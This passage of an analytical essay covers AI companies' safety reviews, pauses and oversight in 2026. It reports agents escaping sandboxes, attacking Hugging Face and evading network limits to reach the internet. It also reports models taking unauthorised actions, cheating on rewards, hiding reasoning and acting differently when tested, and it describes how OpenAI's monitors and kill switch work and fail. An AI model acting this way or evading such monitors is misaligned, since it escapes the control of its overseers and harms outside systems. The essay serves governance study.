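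OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article. Even so, written messages that reporters have read are better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation.

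In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The employees had warned about the same kind of gap. But nobody has shown that the measures they wanted would have covered this test, or that monitoring would have stopped the attack in time, so the evidence doesn't establish that the refusal caused the attack.

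The executives' answer is still the clearest example on record of a self-imposed deadline. They cited the schedule, and didn't argue that the monitoring was unnecessary or that a delay would hurt anyone outside the company. OpenAI showed that the schedule could move when it paused part of its training for two weeks that same summer.

Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman, the chief executive, wasn't closely involved. Whoever answers such an email may be setting aside a safety concern that the person who formally accepts the risk never hears about.

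### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and then decided for each piece of work whether it could resume. This was a stop override, but it avoided one of the usual drawbacks of a sudden stop because the company could restart safe work before it had reviewed everything.

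OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. It held its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place.

OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, a model it thought might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, because of test results. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, as Axios had reported three days earlier, so the executives who ordered it were following the review procedure.

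OpenAI announced on September 1, 25 days after the first warning, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The delay took technical work and also cost OpenAI money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Nobody outside the company knows how much it lost in those 25 days, but the loss didn't make it skip the work. The people who judged the safeguards sufficient also worked for a company that badly wanted to sell the model.

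### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an agent in a training run accessed the internet without permission, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and, by September 25, had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) instead links the pause to several incidents, including agents accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

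The September 20 incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted work on August 28. This doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because the agent may have belonged to another run. But restarting work is a kind of release decision, and it usually gets much less attention than the pause before it.

On September 28 OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. According to Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful than a lazy one but may also be more inclined to take unauthorised actions. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones but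 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

The announcement came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for use in later versions, so it probably lost time and attention more than the work itself. On November 5 it announced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to its newsroom page.

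In this case the review worked as intended, and nobody overrode it. The tests gave a bad result, researchers raised concerns, and the company accepted those concerns despite a planned launch. This is the best evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put deadlines ahead of safety concerns, although it came after two months in which the company had strong reasons to avoid another incident.

### Anthropic's pauses

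In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Some of those tests dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so up to three months passed before the public heard about them.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", PBS reported.

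Meanwhile, both companies were working on new and more powerful models, Fortune (2026) reported in September. The article also described a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. A company can pause one part of its work and continue the rest, so calling it a "pause" can overstate how much work stopped.

### Who ordered the stops, and how fast

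OpenAI didn't say who ordered its summer pauses when it announced them. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Altman said it was a good time to slow down, but this doesn't show that either of them made the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether one executive acted alone or a group agreed, so these cases provide little evidence about which arrangement works better.

The delay in these incidents came from detection. A week passed between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible. A committee that needed three hours to agree on a halt would have added less than 2% to that delay. After the September incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Giving one person the power to stop a system immediately would have made no difference in those cases,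 because that person wouldn't have known there was anything to stop.

### The models that haven't come out

The next decisions may be harder. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI described to Axios a dangerous and growing gap between what the most powerful systems can do and what people can control (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

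Researchers worry that models trained with rewards learn to get the reward by cheating, and that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people watching them. They also say that models can recognise when somebody is testing them and behave differently, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

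If that is right, delaying a launch will solve only part of the problem. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, giving reviewers six weeks instead of three might only produce twice as many reassuring results. They would need a different kind of test, and no one can predict how long it would take to invent one.

Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the models involved were still in testing.

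The Axios sources described fears about future decisions, and most of them can't be identified or questioned. But the financial pressure on Anthropic has become easier to see since it went public. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to speed up training or release until he was confident of the models' safety, and not to give in to commercial or political pressure. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price on the morning the Axios article appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but executives who hold back a product will now see investors' reaction within hours.

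### Releases and deadlines

| Decision | Who decided | Direction | Source of pressure | Effect on the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 features, 2022 | OpenAI's leadership | Release | Product plans | Two lacked approval, according to Hagey | A director found the gap |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Release | Product plans | Approval came afterwards | No known harm |
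| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's leadership | Release | Launch date | Testers had about a week | Dispute over one risk, no known disaster |
| Later models, 2025 | OpenAI's leadership | Release | Competition | Testers had days instead of months | Effect unknown |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, no person named | Release | Favourable user data, no known deadline | Testers' doubts didn't count | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
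| Rollback of that update | OpenAI, no person named | Stop | Harm to users | None | Complete in about a day |
| Requests for monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI executives | Release, by continuing tests | Release schedule | No added safeguards | Attack on Hugging Face followed, no proven link |
| Halt to research runs, July 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Stop | Attack on Hugging Face | Halt came before any review | Work resumed piece by piece |
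| Two-week training pause, 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Stop | Attack on Hugging Face | More testing | Largest run restarted August 28 |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | OpenAI, under its framework | Stop | Test results | More testing | Cleared for release after 25 days |
| Pause on training and tool use, September 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Stop | New unauthorised access | Halt came before the wider review | No end date announced |
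| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Stop | Test results | None, the company accepted the findings | October release cancelled |
| Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Anthropic, no person named | Stop | Unauthorised access during tests | More security work | Several weeks' delay |

As far as the public accounts show, the company could have waited in all six release decisions without leaving anyone outside it in danger. In three of them (GPT-4o, the later models of 2025 and the requests for monitoring), people described pressure to release on time or ahead of rivals. The sycophantic update was the exception, because OpenAI seems to have been in no particular hurry. Removing deadlines wouldn't have prevented that mistake, but giving the testers' doubts more weight might have.

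Five of the seven stops followed harm or an incident. The other two followed test results, before the model involved had hurt anyone. Most of the stops therefore followed emergencies, which the companies' own systems had created.

Few of the thirteen decisions were overrides in the strict sense. Executives shortened the tests, went ahead before approval, or dealt with a warning outside the review. None of the release cases clearly shows an executive releasing a system after reviewers formally rejected it. A rule that applies only when a chief executive overrules the reviewers would therefore have missed nearly all of these actions. Guaranteeing reviewers a minimum testing time that only they could shorten would have covered more of them.

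The pattern may also partly reflect how these decisions become public. Companies announce their pauses, which make them look responsible, while most of the hurried releases came to light through unhappy employees, former directors or reporters.

An employee who is angry about a deadline may call a journalist, but hardly anyone leaks a sensible decision made in a real emergency, and there is no public list of overrides to correct this imbalance. The record is good evidence that executives sometimes cut reviews short for commercial reasons, but it is not enough to estimate how often they do, or how often a quick release has helped.

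Most of this record also concerns OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Kokotajlo blames OpenAI's security in particular but thinks the other companies are not much better. OpenAI's failings may be better known partly because more of its staff have talked, and because it published an account of its worst product decision, which few companies would have done.

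### Falling behind less careful rivals

Executives have a serious argument that deadlines that look self-imposed are responses to an outside danger. If a careful company spends three more weeks on a review, a less careful competitor may take its customers, and the public will then be using a system that is less well guarded. The careful company would also have less money for safety research and less influence over how the industry behaves.

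The companies have some evidence that rivals are close behind. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Axios reported that Logan Graham, a researcher at the company, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within six to 18 months. Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for the same capabilities arriving elsewhere. Anthropic also launched a model on the same day that OpenAI withheld its own. Others argue that restrictions on American companies let China overtake them.

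Three extra weeks for a single review, though, use up only about 12% of a six-month lead and 4% of an 18-month one. The argument is stronger when the delays add up. If a company releases four models a year and each needs three more weeks, with no other work going on in the meantime, it loses 12 weeks a year to a rival that skips them, and a six-month lead would be gone in a little over two years.

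A company that takes this seriously has a reason to speed up all its reviews, by hiring more testers or starting earlier in training. It has much less reason to let an executive skip the review of one model, because saving three weeks would barely change the company's position, while the risk from that model could be very large.

The argument also requires the rival to be less careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't each be more careful than the other. A hurried launch doesn't always keep a dangerous product off the market, either. OpenAI won some attention by launching GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, but the timing doesn't seem to have protected anyone.

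If the danger comes from every company hurrying, the companies can also reduce it together. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the idea. Neither would have much reason to support a slowdown if he thought speed was the only protection against the other. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and a company outside any agreement could still race ahead. An executive may therefore one day have good evidence that a reckless rival is about to release something dangerous, but she would still need to explain how releasing her own unreviewed model would make people safer.

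## Whether safeguards catch a wrong override

An executive who releases an unreviewed model because she expects a reckless rival to move first may be wrong about the rival, the model or both. How much harm her mistake does depends partly on the safeguards in place. Some act before release and some while people are using the system. Others act only after the harm is done, when they can only discourage the next bad override. Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from software companies, hospitals and governments. AI companies have published some results, but from their own tests.

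### A second signature

Requiring a second person to sign off can catch a mistake that the decider has a reason not to see, such as treating a launch date as an emergency. This works only if the second person is free to refuse, and a head of product probably isn't if the decider is the chief executive who sets their bonus.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an outside sign-off is its board's Safety and Security Committee. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person panel, led by Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, that can ask the company to delay a release until it has dealt with a risk. Altman left the panel in 2024, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation but not on the for-profit company's board. Kolter declined to say whether the panel had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders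 therefore can't tell whether it stops bad releases or has never objected to one.

Research on software teams suggests that outside approval often does little to prevent failures. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) surveys software professionals about how they work. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee released changes less often and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report again found no sign that such approval lowered failure rates. A committee that reviews dozens of changes from a one-page summary is unlikely to find a faulty line of code. Teams that wait for approval also tend to release changes in larger batches, which makes faults harder to trace.

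These results transfer only partly to dangerous AI systems. People were reporting on their own teams, and a company may add approvals because it has had failures, which would hide any benefit of the approvals. The failures were also mostly bugs and outages, which are common and repairable. Suppose 10% of a company's changes fail in ordinary ways and another 0.01% fail disastrously. If a committee prevented half the disasters, the overall failure rate would fall from 10.01% to 10.005%. No survey would detect that difference, although the disasters could matter more than all the other failures combined.

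The likely reason for the poor results does apply to AI companies. Forsgren and her co-authors recommended peer review, in which the second signature comes from a teammate who understands the code and reads each change before it goes out. An AI company needs a second signer who has seen the full test results and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, perhaps a tester who reports to the board's committee. A director who signs after reading a memo is independent but has little chance of finding the fault.

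### Reasons and dissent in writing

Having to write down the reasons for an override can expose flaws in a decision that sounded sensible on the phone. It also records what the decider knew at the time, which makes it easier to judge the decision fairly later. Rosenbacke and colleagues' decision record covers the evidence, the objections and the name of the decision's owner. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid. For the biology model, one such condition might be that a prompt that defeats its refusals has appeared online.

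OpenAI had written down its safety assumptions before the training run that went wrong on September 20. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's account, in which the safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model was supposed to find obscure information offline. When its searches failed, it got through the network restrictions to an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent 18 more requests for help with its task. Only the second assumption held, and because both were written down, it was easy to see which part of the safety case needed repair.

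Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It also acknowledged that nobody can yet make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

When people have to give reasons often, the reasons soon become a formality. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg showed this in 2006 using access logs from a Norwegian hospital records system. Staff could open patient records outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. In one month, about 43% of roughly 12,000 users did so, opening the records of about 54% of 99,000 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this happened too often to count as an exception. Many of the reasons came from a ready-made list or explained little, and the log was too large to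 check for misuse. Spending five minutes checking one access for each affected patient would take about 4,450 hours, so reviewing a single month of accesses would take one person about two and a half years.

Most of the staff were probably doing their jobs with permissions that didn't fit how the hospital worked. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the logs to find out what access staff needed, so that they wouldn't have to use the exception. Similarly, if an AI company overrides its review four times a year because the biology tests take too long, it should fix the tests. Unlike the hospital, the company releases few enough models that somebody could read every override file in full.

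### Small releases first

A decision-maker who isn't sure about a system can limit who gets it, what they may use it for and for how long. If an emergency clause covers ten hospitals, a fault in the system directly affects ten hospitals instead of a thousand. This safeguard usually fails gradually, as people add more hospitals because the first ten seem satisfied.

Staged release lets developers check whether a system is safe enough with one group of users before extending it to the next. CrowdStrike, an American security company, skipped this step on July 19, 2024, when it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, put the direct losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion.

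CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. According to the company's analysis, the new file used 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and a fault in the automatic checker let the file through.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent files like this one to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It had in effect exempted a whole class of changes from the safeguard on the grounds that they were urgent. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 machines and waited an hour, it would almost certainly have seen them crash. Other customers would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which is a small loss for most such files. CrowdStrike has since started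 releasing these files in stages too.

This fault was easy to catch because it crashed machines almost immediately. If a fault appears once in every r uses, the chance that n independent uses reveal it is 1 − (1 − 1/r)ⁿ. A fault that appears once in 1,000 uses has a 10% chance of showing up in the first 100 and a 95% chance in the first 3,000. A fault that appears once in a million uses has only a 0.3% chance of showing up in the first 3,000. Staged release therefore catches common faults much better than rare ones. A first group of carefully chosen, honest users also won't reveal what a poisoner could do with the model.

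Limited use can still reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. But staging one system carefully doesn't protect against another that nobody is monitoring. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

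### Monitoring and the order to stop

Monitoring can catch behaviour that no reviewer predicted, but somebody has to act on the alert. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. In its new system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word). Anything suspicious goes to other AI models that examine the model's reasoning and actions, and then to automated investigators that can read the whole transcript. The most serious cases go to people.

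OpenAI tested this system by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment they were supposed to stay in. That would have given staff more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

The replay is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, on an incident it already knew well. A live model might hide its reasoning if it knew it was being watched, and replaying a recording can't test for that. The replay also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose the system monitors 20,000 jobs a day, one in 100,000 is a real escape, and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Even if it catches every escape, staff will get about 20 false alarms a day and one real alarm every five days, so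 about 99 in 100 alarms will be false. Staff who get that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

The September incident tested the system on a live model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failed shutdown led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Some staff may have assumed that a dangerous run would have stopped by itself.

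OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. Since August, alerts about likely breaches of a critical security boundary have gone to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the rule applied to this alert, the teams were about two hours late. The rule is good because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but nobody seems to have enforced it in September.

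On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. OpenAI says this software stops providing output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check in this software because the code for individual research jobs is scattered and changes often. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses its model output until the service returns (Infostart, *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere*, 2026).

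CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, so the decision doesn't have to wait for an executive. This resembles Toyota's andon cord, except that an automated system can also trigger the stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. That should prevent a repeat of September's hesitation, if the automatic stop works this time.

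The 35 seconds start only when somebody or something gives the order. In September the order took two and a half hours to come, more than 250 times as long, so a faster decision would have helped much more than a faster switch. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alert.

Control Room covers research, while OpenAI uses separate systems to withdraw models from public use. Control Room also stops only the model's output. The program using the model may keep running, and an attack script that an agent has already copied to someone else's server could run without further output from the model.

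Cutting everything off when the control system fails makes sense for research, where losing a night of work does little harm. A hospital that depends on a model would need a fallback, such as reading scans in order of arrival, because the cutoff itself could otherwise hurt patients.

### Triggers and expiry dates

Staff hesitate less to stop a deployment if someone has decided in advance when they should. A hospital might expect its scan-sorting software to misplace one urgent scan in 1,000, and agree to return to the previous version if it finds three misplaced scans among the first 500 urgent ones. If errors are independent, the chance of an unnecessary rollback is 1.4% when the software performs as expected, and the chance of a rollback rises to 88% when it makes errors at ten times the expected rate.

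A rollback trigger works only if somebody measures the problem it is meant to catch. In this case, a radiologist would have to check every scan by hand for a while to find the misplaced ones. A trigger based on users' ratings probably wouldn't have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The previous version must also remain available, and staff should have practised switching back to it.

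An expiry date ends an override even if people have forgotten it or don't want to reopen it. The FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine ended only when the agency revoked it, whereas a permission with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it.

Governments that have emergency powers also tend to use them. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions across countries and found that about nine in ten contain such powers. In *Emergencies* (2022), they report that the more power a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Human rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. They hadn't expected the result on deaths, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

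The study undermines the assumption that concentrating power at least saves lives when the emergency is real, but it doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths. Countries with weak public services may both lose more people to floods and give their leaders stronger powers. A chief executive also has far less power to abuse than a government. Still, the study suggests that an organisation should make its emergency exception hard to invoke as well as short.

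### Laws that hold a company to its own rules

A chief executive who can set aside a safety review can often set aside the company's other safeguards too. Some laws now make the company answer to somebody outside it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An executive who breaks the published rules therefore puts the company in breach of the law, even if the release harms nobody.

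The law does much less about an override that the published rules allow. OpenAI lets its leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a rejection isn't in itself a departure from the *Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under the Californian law. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A release could therefore breach the *Frontier Governance Framework* without coming near the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold.

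The penalty is small compared with what a company might gain. In the earlier example, launching a week early earned the company $50 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't make the early launch unprofitable even if the state were certain to impose it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A death caused by loss of control over a model would count as such an incident, but an override that hasn't yet hurt anyone generally wouldn't. If the company releases the biology model on a Friday against the reviewers' advice, it may not have to tell the state while there is still time for withdrawing the model to help.

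New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has chosen to require audits. An auditor could find an unreported override by comparing release dates with the dates on the test reports, but only if the company has kept records of both and shares them.

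The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time they release the model. If the office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim report immediately. The company must still judge the risk acceptable before release, but the AI Office could wait three weeks for the evidence behind that judgement.

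European fines are large enough to matter. For breaches of the AI Act itself, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. The $50 million gain would not be worth it if the chance of paying the full fine were more than one in six.

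### Employees who report

Regulators and directors can't act on an override they never hear about, but employees may know of one that the company left out of its records.

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Many other employees who might notice a problem, such as a salesperson who hears that a model skipped its tests, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. In Europe, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the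 AI Act since August 2026.

Reports often come too late to stop a release. The two OpenAI employees who asked for more monitoring in 2026 warned the company in time, but the executives they wrote to kept to the schedule. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from the internal channel with their directors at least every quarter, but a quarterly report can come too late for a release planned within days. A company could send any warning about an imminent release to the board's safety committee the day it arrives.

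### Review with consequences

Reviewers can later find that an emergency wasn't real, and expecting a review may make the decision-maker more careful. Neither is likely if the decision-maker chooses the reviewers or if nothing happens when they find fault.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI won't resume training the model involved in the September incident and plans a fresh run with further alignment work, so the company gave up work it had already paid for. Deciding what should happen to the people involved is harder. A head of security who expects to lose her job over any mistake may refuse to act during a real attack or leave awkward facts out of the record. Punishment makes more sense for hiding a dissent or inventing an emergency. After an honest misjudgement, the company could require a second signature on her next override.

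Reviewers need a record written before the outcome was known. The example below is for the hypothetical attack on the hospital networks. The head of security could write it in about fifteen minutes while engineers prepare the system.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Saturday, 02:40. Give the unreviewed model to security teams at ten named hospitals, to find and close one software flaw. |
| Owner and second signature | Head of security decides. The on-call tester, who reports to the board's safety committee, has read the test results and signs. |
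| Emergency | Attackers have shut down four hospitals since midnight. The national cybersecurity agency confirmed the attack by phone at 02:15. |
| Alternatives | An older, reviewed model missed the flaw. Six hospitals can't disconnect the affected machines without endangering patients. |
| Evidence | Two of five planned tests complete. In one trial out of 40, the model changed a setting that nobody had asked it to change. |
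| Dissent | A second tester wants two more days because of that trial. Answer: hospital technicians will approve every change by hand. |
| Trigger for stopping | Any change without a technician's approval, or five minutes without working logs. Any engineer on duty or hospital technician may stop the system. |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 02:40. An extension needs three of the five reviewers, who start a two-day fast-track review now. |
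| Notice | Board's safety committee by 03:00. Regulator and reviewers receive all the evidence by Sunday, 02:40. |
| After-the-fact review | Three people who took no part report within 30 days. If the emergency wasn't real, the company gives up any revenue from the release. |
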